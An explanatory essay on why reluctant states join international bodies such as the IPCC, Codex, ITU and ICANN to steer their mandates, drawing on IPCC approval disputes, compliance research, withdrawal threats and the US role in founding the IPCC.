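# When states join international bodies to steer them rather than be bound by them

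## What it means to join a body in order to steer it

Governments sometimes join an international body less to accept its rules than to influence them. In October 2018, at a meeting in Incheon, South Korea, Saudi Arabia objected to a passage in a summary by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. The passage described how far countries' pledges fell short of holding global warming to 1.5°C. Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection when the chairs were about to record it in a footnote, according to unnamed participants cited in AFP's *S. Arabia backs down from blocking UN climate report* (2018).

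Saudi Arabia was steering when it held up the text. A state steers a body when it uses its membership to shape what the body may do, publish or decide, so that the body constrains it less. A state is bound when a rule or finding makes it act differently from how it would have acted anyway, or makes it lose money or standing if it refuses. In Incheon, membership gave Saudi Arabia the power to delay everyone else, but it also made the footnote a threat, since governments rarely want to be named in a footnote to a scientific summary. Saudi Arabia still gained something. By then the passage no longer explicitly mentioned "nationally determined contributions", the official name for the pledges, and the chair put the Saudi and Egyptian objections into the report of the meeting, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018) records.

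A reluctant state takes part in a body but would rather the body had little power over it. The term describes a state's relation to a particular body, so the same government can be reluctant in one and eager in another. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for industrialised countries, but its delegates kept attending the Protocol's meetings and sometimes blocked items there (De Pryck, Viola and colleagues, 2025, *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*). The European Union, usually the most willing of the large parties in climate talks, spent years with the United States and Australia resisting a separate agenda item for adaptation, meaning help for countries to cope with warming.

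A reluctant state has most reason to steer a substantive mandate. A body's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that its founders or members have given it. The mandate is substantive if it lets the body reach and publish findings or rules that a powerful member dislikes, with some consequence. A forum where ministers exchange views also has a mandate, but states have little need to argue over it.

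### How an international body works

Most bodies start from a founding text, which for the UN or the International Monetary Fund is a treaty. In the textbook *International Organizations*, Hurd points out that states consent when they join and again each time they decide whether to comply. States also examine the terms before joining. The United States helped to create the International Criminal Court and then refused to join, because in the American view the founding treaty leaves the prosecutor and judges too much autonomy. Other bodies have less formal origins, in a resolution by existing organisations or even in company law.

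The plenary, a meeting of all member governments, makes the decisions. Between meetings, a secretariat of permanent staff keeps the body running, often alongside a small elected committee that plans the work. Experts do the technical work in working groups, and governments' influence over those groups varies widely. At the IPCC, governments nominate authors and comment on drafts, but they may not edit the book-length chapters.

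Decision rules matter as much as membership. Under consensus, a text passes only if no member formally objects, so one delegation can block a decision. Voting removes that power, but the losing side may ignore the result. Some bodies mix the two. The IPCC's rules require members to make every effort to reach consensus and, if they fail, to explain the differing views and record them on request. This provision was so unfamiliar in 2018 that delegates had to look up the rules. Consensus also treats members unequally in practice. Each has a veto on paper, but De Pryck and colleagues find that some countries, both rich and poor, have used it far more than others.

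A body's output may bind a state tightly or hardly at all. A treaty duty is an obligation in international law. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, for instance, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The General Assembly, where every member has a vote, can only recommend, and Hurd thinks many states would have stayed out of the UN had the Assembly been able to compel them. A voluntary standard is a technical specification, such as a limit on pesticide residue in fruit, which governments and firms may adopt or ignore. It can gain legal force later if a trade treaty or a national law refers to it. An advisory report contains findings and creates no duty. The American delegate in Incheon said explicitly that accepting the IPCC's report did not mean endorsing its contents.

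Even treaty duties usually lack a means of enforcement. The IMF can withhold a loan and the World Trade Organization can authorise trade sanctions, but in most bodies a rule-breaker risks at most a damaged reputation. States often comply anyway. Most of those that lose a case at the International Court of Justice eventually change their policy, although the court can do almost nothing to make them. Hurd offers several explanations, including that only cases governments can tolerate losing may reach judgment. An excellent compliance record leaves a similar doubt about any body, because its members may be obeying the rules or may have steered them towards what they were already doing. The useful measure is depth, the extent to which a body makes states act differently from how they otherwise would.

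Advisory reports can have consequences too, which explains why governments fight over their wording. The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, helped to bring about the UN climate convention of 1992, and its later ones have fed the negotiations under that convention. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008) argues for involving governments because they cannot easily dismiss a report that they have shaped and approved. Sir John Houghton, a former co-chair of the IPCC's working group on physical science, thought that without governments the reports would end up "on the shelf or in the waste bin". On this argument, the access that lets governments steer a report also gives it political weight, so a body cannot shut them out without losing some of that weight.

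### The bodies

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. It assesses published studies and does no research of its own. It completed six full assessments between 1990 and 2023, along with special reports, including one in 2018. The 195 member governments accept the long reports as a whole, but they approve the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that ministers and journalists read, line by line. Staff project the text on a screen, and a sentence stays open until the governments in the room agree to it.

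The Codex Alimentarius Commission writes international food standards, including limits on additives and veterinary drugs and rules on labelling. Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, set it up in the early 1960s, and it first met in 1963. Its standards are voluntary, but World Trade Organization rules have given them weight in trade disputes since 1995. Its members, 188 states and the European Union, decide by consensus when possible and otherwise by vote.

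The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is by far the oldest of the four. Twenty European states founded it in Paris in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks, and it is now a UN agency with more than 190 member states. Its Radio Regulations, which allocate radio frequencies and satellite orbits, are a binding treaty, while its technical standards, known as recommendations, are voluntary. Member states elect the leadership and set policy at a conference every four years. Companies can join the technical groups and submit proposals.

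Unlike the other bodies, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a non-profit company, founded under Californian law in 1998, rather than an intergovernmental organisation. It coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses through policies and contracts with the firms that run them. Its board of directors makes decisions based on proposals from groups of businesses, engineers and internet users. Governments sit on an advisory committee, although the United States held a supervisory contract with the company until 2016.

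Two much younger bodies deal with artificial intelligence. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its forty experts serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on what AI does and may do. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024 and has no founding treaty. It connects government offices that test advanced AI models and study their risks.

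### How steering shows, and why motive is hard to prove

Delegates seldom say that they want a body to be weak, so observers have to infer it from conduct. One sign is a dispute over procedure when the real stake is substance. A delegation can slow a text by disputing the agenda, the papers or the timetable, without contesting a single finding. In March 2026 Saudi Arabia and India asked the IPCC to delay its next major report until 2029, as The Jakarta Post's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (2026) reported. The delay would leave the 2028 UN climate conference without the report. Hughes, in *The Politics of Approval* (2024), a study of IPCC approval sessions, describes smaller tactics of the same kind, such as reopening paragraphs that the meeting has already agreed, or staying away from the side group that drafts a compromise and then rejecting the compromise in plenary.

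A difference between what a government argues in public and what it argues in private reveals more about its aims, when anyone can see it. Robert Stavins, who helped write the IPCC's 2014 report, wrote afterwards that delegates behind closed doors were frank about wanting to remove text that might harm their position in the climate negotiations. At the Incheon meeting to approve the IPCC's 1.5°C report, a side group argued for more than seven hours over the words "principle of equity and fairness". *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* (Bose and Raman, 2018) reports that the US delegation first insisted that nothing could go into the summary unless it was in the underlying report. After Egypt and others showed that the words were there, the Americans still refused them, now on the ground that parties to the climate talks might treat them as backed by science. The final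 text has "equity as well as effectiveness".

Evidence of this kind is scarce, partly because Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not attribute remarks in the IPCC's side groups to countries. It also comes from people with a stake. Stavins had just lost much of his own section, and Bose and Raman write for a network that champions developing countries. But a gap can also appear in the public record. Two months after Incheon, the Saudi negotiator Ayman Shasly told Hickman (2018), in *The Carbon Brief Interview*, that his message to fellow climate negotiators was "to stay away from the IPCC" and leave the scientists to their work. He also described how the authors had taken the ocean out of a figure after he questioned it, and he cited how easily they changed it as evidence that the science was poor.

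Proposals that narrow a body's scope are the easiest sign of steering to document, because they leave a trace in the text. In 2018 Saudi Arabia argued that national pledges lay outside the mandate and agreed outline of an IPCC report. Appealing to the mandate is not suspicious in itself, and the European Union read the same outline, which the panel had adopted in 2016, as requiring an assessment of the pledges. The Saudi reading counts as steering because it would have left the IPCC with less to publish about its members' own policies. During the approval of the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions, Saudi delegates intervened seven times to insert the word "unabated" into sentences about reducing emissions. The word limits such sentences to emissions that are not captured, which leaves room for oil and gas with carbon capture.

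Saudi Arabia appears so often in this literature partly because its delegates are persistent and partly because others leave the objecting to them. Hughes calls the country an easy target, and notes that states with equally deep interests in fossil fuels can let the Saudis object without losing any goodwill themselves. The record of who spoke therefore understates how many governments were content with the result. When the panel approved its summary of the whole sixth assessment in 2023, Saudi Arabia, China and the United States were among the countries that significantly altered the text, according to The Japan Times (2023).

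Motive is harder to prove, because the same conduct often has an innocent explanation. Shasly complained that his experts had spent four months on the June draft of the 2018 summary, only to receive a new version the night before the session. His complaint was accurate, and Tanzania, Egypt, Pakistan, India, Mali and Bolivia supported it at the session. But the new version was late for a good reason, since the authors had been working through more than 3,600 government comments.

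Capacity is also a constraint. An approval session splits into parallel groups and runs through the night, so a country needs at least two delegates to follow it. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one of the sessions Hughes examined, 104 sent one delegate on average. A delegate from one of these countries who tells the plenary that nobody consulted them is probably telling the truth. The 2023 session overran into a weekend after many delegates from developing countries had arranged to fly home, and Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting* quotes one who was close to tears over their exclusion. The complaint is less plausible from the Saudi delegation, which Hughes describes as a highly skilled team.

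Ordinary representation, which is what governments send delegates to do, can also shape a text. Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago intervened constantly during the approval of the sixth assessment's three main reports, usually to support the authors and the 1.5°C goal. They were pursuing a national interest, survival, and shaped the text as deliberately as any oil exporter. But they were not steering in the sense defined here, because they wanted findings that would put more pressure on governments, including their own. A government's moral convictions can also coincide with its interests. China has long insisted that developed countries must act first on climate change, and De Pryck and colleagues cite research that finds a strongly held moral view behind this, as well as the obvious economic convenience. Shasly argued against the 2018 report on the grounds of fairness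 to poorer countries and the cost of the transition, and outsiders cannot know how much of this he believed.

"Steering" can describe only what a state does with its membership and whose burden the result eases, not whether its delegates are sincere. A single complaint about late papers is very weak evidence of steering. The evidence is stronger when a government makes the same demand at session after session, or keeps making it after losing the argument for it, as the Americans did over equity.

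## Why a state that does not want to be bound joins anyway

A government that does not want a new international body can stay out, join and steer it, build a rival, or join and leave later.

A state that stays out pays no dues and accepts no duties, but it does not see the drafts, cannot block a decision, and leaves the decisions to governments that want a stronger body. After the United States announced in 2025 that it would leave the World Health Organization, the remaining members adopted a pandemic treaty. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) doubt that so broad and binding a treaty would have been possible with the United States still taking part. An outsider can also be affected by rules it did not write, for instance when its firms export to countries that apply them.

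A state that joins gains information, standing and, where decisions require consensus, a veto. Japan became a founding member of the International Labour Organization in 1919 because it wanted recognition as a major power, although its government feared that foreigners would use the body to restrict Japanese labour policy. Some states join to keep a rival from gaining influence. The United States returned to UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in 2023 partly because its absence had given China a freer hand in setting global standards there. Obstructive members are unlikely to be expelled, since few founding charters allow expulsion for breaking the rules. But membership makes a state's objections visible, as happened to Saudi Arabia in Incheon, and lends weight to findings that the state may later want to dismiss.

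Founding a rival body gives states control over its mandate and membership. Between 1949 and 1952, the Soviet Union and other Eastern European states formed regional organisations and left the World Health Organization, UNESCO and several other global bodies. China led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016 alongside the older American- and Japanese-led development banks. But building a rival takes years of funding and diplomacy, and the original body continues to operate without its critics.

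A state that joins with the option of leaving can postpone deciding whether to be bound. It has a say while the mandate is taking shape and can threaten to leave if it dislikes the result. This is attractive only if membership does not change the state's conduct much in the meantime, and political scientists have argued for decades over whether it does. Martin and Simmons (1998), in *Theories and Empirical Studies of International Institutions*, urged their colleagues to treat institutions both as something governments choose strategically and as something that then limits them, though the two have proved difficult to separate.

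### Do agreements constrain states or only select them?

In the early 1990s a group of scholars, among them Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, observed that states keep most of their treaty commitments even though they are rarely punished for lapses. They attributed the lapses to vague wording, weak administration or economic shocks, and recommended advice and transparency over sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that states mostly comply but rejected the group's conclusion. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She is delighted to count about as few mistakes in each, but does not consider that her orchestras may have switched to easier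 pieces.

Governments also choose what they agree to, and they seldom spend years negotiating a text they expect to break. High compliance may therefore mean only that the agreement was shallow. Many of the agreements that Downs and his co-authors examined had little depth. SALT II, the American-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in CFCs, the gases that destroy the ozone layer, came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Governments reached consensus on the Mediterranean Plan, a programme against marine pollution, by removing every meaningful limit on dumping, and the pollution got worse.

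Downs and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of two countries that would each set tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. Both gain from a deal to cut tariffs, but each could gain more for a while by cheating, and as the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. The threat of two periods of high tariffs is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even the threat of a permanent return to high tariffs cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 per cent. In this model, a body that cannot punish anyone can sustain only shallow agreements.

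The argument fits agreements in which each party wants the others to comply while it cheats, but it fits less well where nobody gains from cheating. A state may change its practice a good deal to use the same radio distress frequency as everyone else, for example, but it needs no threat to keep using it. Downs and his co-authors concede that some deep agreements have had little enforcement. The START treaty cut American and Soviet warheads by about 40 per cent, although they hesitate to count it because the Soviet system they would need for comparison no longer existed. The Montreal Protocol has also turned out better than they judged. In 1990 its members replaced a commitment to halve CFC use with one to end it.

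Agreements can also attract certain kinds of states. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) offers a good test because its members choose whether to accept Article VIII of its treaty. A member that accepts promises not to restrict payments for trade and other ordinary dealings with foreigners, known as the current account. It cannot formally take the promise back, and the Fund neither rewards acceptance nor punishes refusal. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than other members to impose restrictions. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) reexamines Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997.

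In the raw figures, signatories restricted payments in about a quarter of the years on record and non-signatories in about three-quarters. But much of the improvement came before signing. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before they signed, and the Fund prefers countries to remove most of their restrictions first. Von Stein then built a statistical model to account for factors that can't be measured directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets. In this model, signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year after lifting controls, and had almost no effect from the second year on. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because becoming a signatory takes enough effort to deter governments that do not intend to comply.

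Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They argue that a treaty can both screen and constrain, because a government that signs in good faith may later face a crisis and want to backslide after it has staked its reputation. A government may also clean up early because it plans to sign, so the early improvement is partly an effect of the treaty. Their statistical objection was more damaging. Von Stein's model contained a variable that almost perfectly predicted whether a country had signed, which makes its estimates unreliable. When Simmons and Hopkins changed her modelling choices one at a time, the correction for unmeasured factors lowered the first-year effect only from about 14 points to about 10. Other choices, such as how to treat the passage of time, accounted for most of the gap between her result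 and the original one.

They then matched signatories with similar countries that had not signed, comparing six-year stretches of each country's history. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories. Signing lowered the probability of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1, so the effect could be trivial or very large. They also acknowledge that matching corrects only for measured differences.

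Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, revisited the dispute with a model that allows for unmeasured factors but relies less on assumptions about their statistical distribution. They estimate that signing lowered the probability of restrictions by 5.9 percentage points among signatories and would have lowered it by 10.5 points among countries that had not signed, which suggests that those who stayed out would have had to change more. The effect stayed between 5 and 10 points for a decade. They conclude that von Stein was right about screening and Simmons about constraint. Their estimate is probably the best of the three, and it shows a small effect.

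The IMF result applies only partly to bodies like the IPCC or Codex. The Fund encourages countries to sign when they are ready, and signatories cannot change the wording of the promise. The IPCC and Codex admit nearly every state, ready or not, and their members are still writing the text. A reluctant state can therefore join without conforming first and try to shape the output from inside. Compliance with such a body is likely to reflect states choosing commitments they can easily meet, as Downs and his co-authors described.

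Some governments accept even fixed rules without meaning to keep them. In her 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons calls them strategic ratifiers. They ratify because other countries have done so and staying out would attract criticism, and they expect to avoid having to comply, at least for some time. This seems to conflict with what she and Hopkins wrote about Article VIII, that generally only a government that intends to comply would be willing to commit. Committing without intending to comply is probably harder under Article VIII, because the IMF reviews its members' payment restrictions every year and investors watch the results, whereas a government can ratify a human rights treaty without changing anything beforehand.

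A government may also misjudge how much joining will hurt its leaders. Kenya was already a member of the International Criminal Court when the court charged two politicians, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, over the violence that followed the 2007 election. According to research by Stephen Chaudoin, described on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, the charges lost Kenyatta considerable support in regions where he had been moderately popular and made little difference where he was very strong or very weak. They also united the two men, who had been on opposite sides of the violence, and Kenyatta won the presidency in 2013. In Chaudoin's model, outside pressure mobilizes opponents of compliance as well as supporters, and it changes the outcome only where the two sides are about equally strong.

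### Opponents who help to design the body

A reluctant state that wants to weaken a body does best to join early. The political scientist Terry Moe made a similar argument about American regulators in his 1989 chapter *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*. A law that creates an agency usually needs votes from some of its opponents, who trade them for a structure that weakens the agency. In the 1970 compromise that produced the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, Congress gave research to a separate institute in another department and appeals against penalties to an independent commission. Moe expects opponents to keep looking, after the law has passed, for "opportunities to impose structures of their own that will inhibit the agency's performance", in a passage quoted in adambrown.info's reading notes on the chapter. But he considers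 the choices made at the founding far more lasting and consequential than any later ones.

Opponents of an international body have more leverage than the opponents of American agencies that Moe studied. An American company that loses the political fight over OSHA must still obey it, but a state can stay out, so founders who want it to join have to offer it something. If the founding conference decides by consensus, any government there can also block the agreement, as a senator with the deciding vote can block a bill.

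The reluctant state loses this leverage, and any say over the design, if the founders decide to go ahead without it. Moe argues that an agency's supporters also tie it down with detailed rules, because they fear that their opponents will control it after some future election. The founders of an international body may do the same if they fear a hostile majority or chair, so a clumsy structure does not prove that opponents shaped it. Moe's argument is most useful as a prompt to look at who asked for each restriction in a mandate, and what they got in return.

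### When the others should leave a reluctant state out

The willing states also face a choice between a deep agreement among themselves and a shallower one that includes everybody. Downs and his co-authors raise the possibility of admitting only states that will seldom need to break the rules, so that the members can set and enforce deeper ones. This might explain why many deep regimes have few members. They answered "We do not know" to the question of whether governments must choose between tackling a problem aggressively and building a wide community of states.

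A small example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that five states negotiate over a harmful activity. Four willing states want an agreement of depth 9, 8, 7 and 6, and a reluctant state wants 2. Under consensus no state accepts more than it wants, so the depth is the lowest wish among the members. That is 6 if the reluctant state stays out and 2 if it joins. Let the effect of the agreement be its depth times the share of the activity that it covers, and let the reluctant state hold a share *s*. With all five states inside, the agreement covers everything and its effect is 2 × 1 = 2. With only the willing four, the effect is 6(1 − *s*). The two are equal when

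6(1 − *s*) = 2, or *s* = 2/3.

Suppose the willing states want an agreement of depth 6, but the reluctant state will accept only 2. If the reluctant state holds 40 per cent of the activity, an agreement without it achieves 6 × 0.6 = 3.6, compared with 2 for one that includes it, so the willing states should go ahead alone. If it holds 80 per cent, leaving it out achieves only 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, so the shallow agreement does more good. The break-even share is one minus the ratio of the shallow depth to the deep one, so a less reluctant state is worth admitting at a smaller size. A state that wanted a depth of 5 would be worth including if it held more than a sixth of the activity.

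The same test applies to the least ambitious of the willing states. Suppose the reluctant state holds 40 per cent and the other four hold 15 per cent each. Dropping the state that wants 6 would raise the depth to 7 but cut the coverage to 45 per cent, for an effect of 3.15. That is less than the 3.6 from all four, so they should stay together.

If the reluctant state's share is 40 per cent, its entry cuts the agreement's effect by almost half, even though membership rises from four to five, coverage rises from 60 to 100 per cent, and every member complies. The reluctant state accepts nothing it did not already want, and it lowers the others' commitments from 6 to 2. It has good reason to join if the others' deeper rules would hurt it, for example because it sells them the product they mean to restrict.

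The model leaves out several things that can reverse its conclusion. It treats wishes as fixed, although governments may learn from years of shared evidence and come to want more. It also assumes consensus. Under majority voting, the five states would settle on 7, the middle wish. If the reluctant state then ignored the result, the effect would be 7(1 − *s*). When *s* is 40 per cent, this is 4.2, more than the willing four achieve by consensus on their own. However, a reluctant state may refuse to join a body that can outvote it.

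The Montreal Protocol began as a modest agreement and deepened within three years, so a low starting depth is a poor guide to where a body will end up. But a reluctant member with a veto can block every step, including the first. The activity may also move to the state that stayed out, as polluting factories can, which raises *s* over time and strengthens the case for bringing that state in. Members can also leave, so the depth a government accepts today depends partly on how easily it could leave later.

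### Leaving, and threatening to leave

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that dissatisfied members of an organisation can leave or complain, and that their complaints carry more weight if they could plausibly leave. A steering state complains and threatens to leave. In the example above, the strength of that threat depends on the state's share of the activity, so the others will concede a good deal to keep a state with 80 per cent but very little to keep one with 5 per cent.

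Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found 488 exits since 1914, across 198 countries and 534 organisations. They relied mainly on news reports, which probably miss some departures from small organisations. About a fifth of the exits were suspensions, in which the other members forced a state out. The other 387 were voluntary withdrawals, three or four a year between 1914 and 2022. That rate has not risen, although the number of organisations has.

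States are more likely to leave when their preferences have drifted from those of other members or when they are losing power. A declining state expects a worse bargain later, so it has reason to push for a new one now, while a rising state can wait. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see most withdrawals as a last attempt to renegotiate after votes, money and diplomacy inside the organisation have failed. They find no systematic link with populist or nationalist governments. They also find that states are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement, although a state that wanted to avoid being bound should be keenest to leave those. Other political scientists find that handing authority to an organisation does drive exits, particularly by democracies.

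By some calculations, governments never carry out about 90 per cent of their threats to leave. These include bluffs that other members ignored as well as threats that won concessions, so the figure does not measure how often threats work. Some clearly succeeded. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. It obtained lower costs, especially in relation to China, and cancelled its departure before the waiting period ended. In a 1959 dispute over whaling quotas, Britain and Japan dropped their threats to leave the International Whaling Commission after members adjusted the policy. The Netherlands left anyway and returned in 1962 after further reforms. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, members often adapt an organisation to accommodate a state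 that threatens to leave, and sometimes they do so after it has left.

Carrying out a threat to leave harms a state's reputation more than its finances. In *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that after a country withdraws, investors see more political risk in it, it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, and other states become less willing to sign treaties with it. The material losses from leaving economic organisations were limited on average, partly because governments tend to leave where they would lose little. A government that too often threatens to leave also loses credibility.

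About half of the states that withdraw come back. The United States left UNESCO under President Reagan, returned in 2003, left in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. The 2003 return followed budget cuts and hiring changes that Washington had wanted, so the exit may have achieved something. But Washington also wanted international support for the Iraq war, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think exit alone rarely brings deep reform.

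In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, including the IPCC. This fits the idea that states consider their influence when deciding whether to leave. Only a handful of the 66 are formal intergovernmental organisations, of which the United States belongs to about 90. It stayed in the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes.

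When a state leaves, the remaining members lose money, expertise and sometimes leadership. One departure seldom leads to others, but a powerful state's departure can. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight other countries followed over the next five years. Organisations usually survive departures. Losing founding members raises the risk of collapse, but losing an economically powerful state can help an organisation survive, because the remaining members agree with one another more. That possibility limits the concessions a reluctant state can win by threatening to leave.

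A state that leaves an international body gives up its say in that body's decisions. Japan announced its departure from the International Whaling Commission in 2018, after many failed attempts to change the moratorium on commercial whaling. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next year, but it can no longer vote on the moratorium.

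## Writing the mandate: the United States and the founding of the IPCC

The United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave the IPCC, which it had done more than any other government to create. In the mid-1980s it was the largest emitter of greenhouse gases, and its White House opposed any action on climate change. It was also the UN's biggest funder and the leader in climate research, so it had influence in the agencies that would found the panel. American officials proposed the panel, drafted much of its design and obtained one of its most important posts.

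### The Villach meeting and the advisory group

In October 1985 an international group of scientists met in Villach, Austria, at the invitation of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU). They attended in a personal capacity, and most came from developed countries. They agreed that the first half of the twenty-first century would bring a rise in global temperature greater than any in human history. They asked the three organisations to set up a small task force, which could start work towards a global convention if one proved necessary.

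Governments had just signed the Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer, which UNEP had steered through negotiation, and Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's Egyptian head, already wanted to do the same for climate. He began consulting the WMO and ICSU about a treaty, and wrote to George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, urging the United States to act.

In July 1986 the three organisations created the task force as the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG), and each chose two of its six members. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist and member of the group, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". In the most detailed study of the panel's origins, *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, Agrawala (1997) blames the group's weakness on the haste with which the organisations set it up. They gave it no list of questions to study and did not require it to report to national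 governments or even to their own governing bodies. One observer compared its members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations.

Another member, Gordon Goodman, got money from an American foundation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, for two workshops in the autumn of 1987, in Villach and Bellagio, Italy. The group lent its name, but many of its members were too busy to have much control over the discussion. Participants proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade and sea level rise to between 20 and 50 millimetres per decade. Agrawala thinks the science could not support such general limits even ten years later, and that scientists had no special authority to decide how much warming a society should tolerate.

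### The compromise in Washington

Tolba's letter went to the National Climate Program Policy Board, where US agencies coordinated their work on climate. The agencies already disagreed. In 1983 the National Academy of Sciences had confirmed that rising carbon dioxide would warm the planet but advised caution about policy, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had warned of possible catastrophe. In their history *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, the EPA officials Hecht and Tirpak liken the Academy's report to a flashing yellow light and the EPA's to a flashing red one.

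Most agencies on the board opposed negotiating a convention. Senior officials considered the evidence incomplete and contradictory and expected any action to be expensive. The Energy Department objected that the Villach report was inadequate because government officials had not prepared it. Agrawala suspects that rivalry also played a part, since the department had been running its own climate assessment, had competed with the Villach organisers for the same scientists, and had tried with little success to promote its work at the 1985 meeting. The EPA and the State Department supported a convention but suggested that governments first carry out a joint scientific assessment.

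The agencies settled on an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. This gave the Energy Department the official experts it wanted, let the White House put off decisions, and gave the EPA and the State Department a step towards a treaty. Hecht and Tirpak write that some agencies saw it as a way to "buy time", while others had in mind the scientific assessments that had helped bring about agreement on ozone.

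The proposal also limited the influence of Tolba, UNEP's director. He had alienated several of Washington's Latin American allies during the ozone talks, and American officials did not want him to run the climate issue in the same way. But the WMO alone lacked expertise in policy, so the officials proposed that it and UNEP sponsor the new body jointly. ICSU, a non-governmental organisation more interested in research, dropped out.

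Hecht and Tirpak are the main source for the board's debate, and Agrawala relies on them. They may portray their own agency too favorably, and Hecht helped with one of the early designs for the panel. But declassified papers about the ozone negotiations show the same division. Wampler (2015), in *U.S. Climate Change Policy in the 1980s*, describes how the State Department and the EPA fought off attempts by the Interior Department and the White House budget office to weaken the American position in 1987, until President Reagan overruled the objectors. The U.S. government was reluctant on balance when it helped to found the IPCC, but some of its departments wanted a treaty.

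### From a mechanism to a panel

The proposal moved quickly through the WMO, whose members are represented mainly by their national weather services. In May 1987 its congress, the meeting of all member states, asked the smaller Executive Council to find "appropriate mechanisms" for further work on greenhouse gases. About a week later the Council asked the WMO's Secretary-General to work with Tolba to set up an intergovernmental mechanism to assess the "magnitude, impact and potential timing" of climate change. Agrawala dates the Council's resolution to early June, while Skodvin's chapter on the panel's founding, *Origin and Design*, dates it to May. UNEP's governing body endorsed the plan soon afterwards.

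The 1987 wording covered the science and effects of climate change but not what governments might do about it. That narrow mandate would have suited a reluctant state, but it grew over the next eighteen months, partly because N. Sundararaman, an American aviation scientist on loan to the WMO, pressed former colleagues in Washington to make the new assessment as broad as the US climate assessment he had started out on in the early 1970s. In the summer of 1988 the WMO and UNEP expanded the tentative terms of reference to include responses to climate change. The founding resolution, WMO's *Res. 4 (EC-XL)* (1988), charged the panel with assessing the scientific information and formulating "realistic response strategies".

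Malta wanted to go further. Weeks before the panel first met, it introduced a draft resolution in the UN General Assembly asking the panel for recommendations on existing climate law and on the possible contents of a convention. The Assembly adopted it. Most American agencies had opposed a treaty and proposed the panel instead, but a small state had now made a possible treaty part of the panel's work.

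The United States also had less control over the design than its influence suggests. Officials in several agencies refined the plans in 1987 and early 1988, largely in private, and Agrawala could not establish exactly who contributed what. Washington never formally submitted the resulting proposal, partly because the US representative to the WMO opposed it. The WMO's Secretary-General, Godwin Obasi, sent governments a slightly altered version on 25 March 1988 and asked whether they wished to take part. He wanted a panel small enough to work efficiently, so the first plenary adopted a small core membership for each working group. The panel abandoned the idea in 1989 because developing countries wanted to join.

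### What the word "intergovernmental" changed

Because the IPCC is intergovernmental, its members are states. The organisers of the Villach meeting had chosen scientists to speak as individuals, and the heads of three organisations had picked the AGGG. The IPCC's founding resolution made the choice of representative "the sole prerogative of sovereign governments", though it encouraged them to send senior people who knew the subject. (The UN's AI panel of 2025 is closer to the older model.) Skodvin points out that because governments also nominate report authors, they are not necessarily chosen mainly for scientific merit.

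Membership also gave governments power over the findings. The participants in Bellagio could publish whatever they agreed on, but governments had to review and approve the IPCC's first summaries for policymakers before their release in 1990. A government could therefore delay a conclusion or bargain over its wording, as Saudi Arabia did in Incheon in 2018. It could also delay its own decisions by arguing that it should wait for the report.

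The American government certainly wanted officials to take part in the panel, but the evidence that it planned for them to paralyse the panel is much weaker. Some historians think the founders meant the panel to fail. *International Cooperation* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics, calls the Reagan administration the panel's "principal architect" and the consensus rule a deliberate "recipe for paralysis". It also describes American lobbyists with ties to the fossil fuel industry advising Saudi Arabia and Nigeria at an early meeting on procedure. But the founding resolution contains no decision rule. According to Agrawala, the panel made line-by-line approval a formal requirement in June 1993, when Bolin was its chairman and it wanted its reports to carry weight with treaty negotiators.

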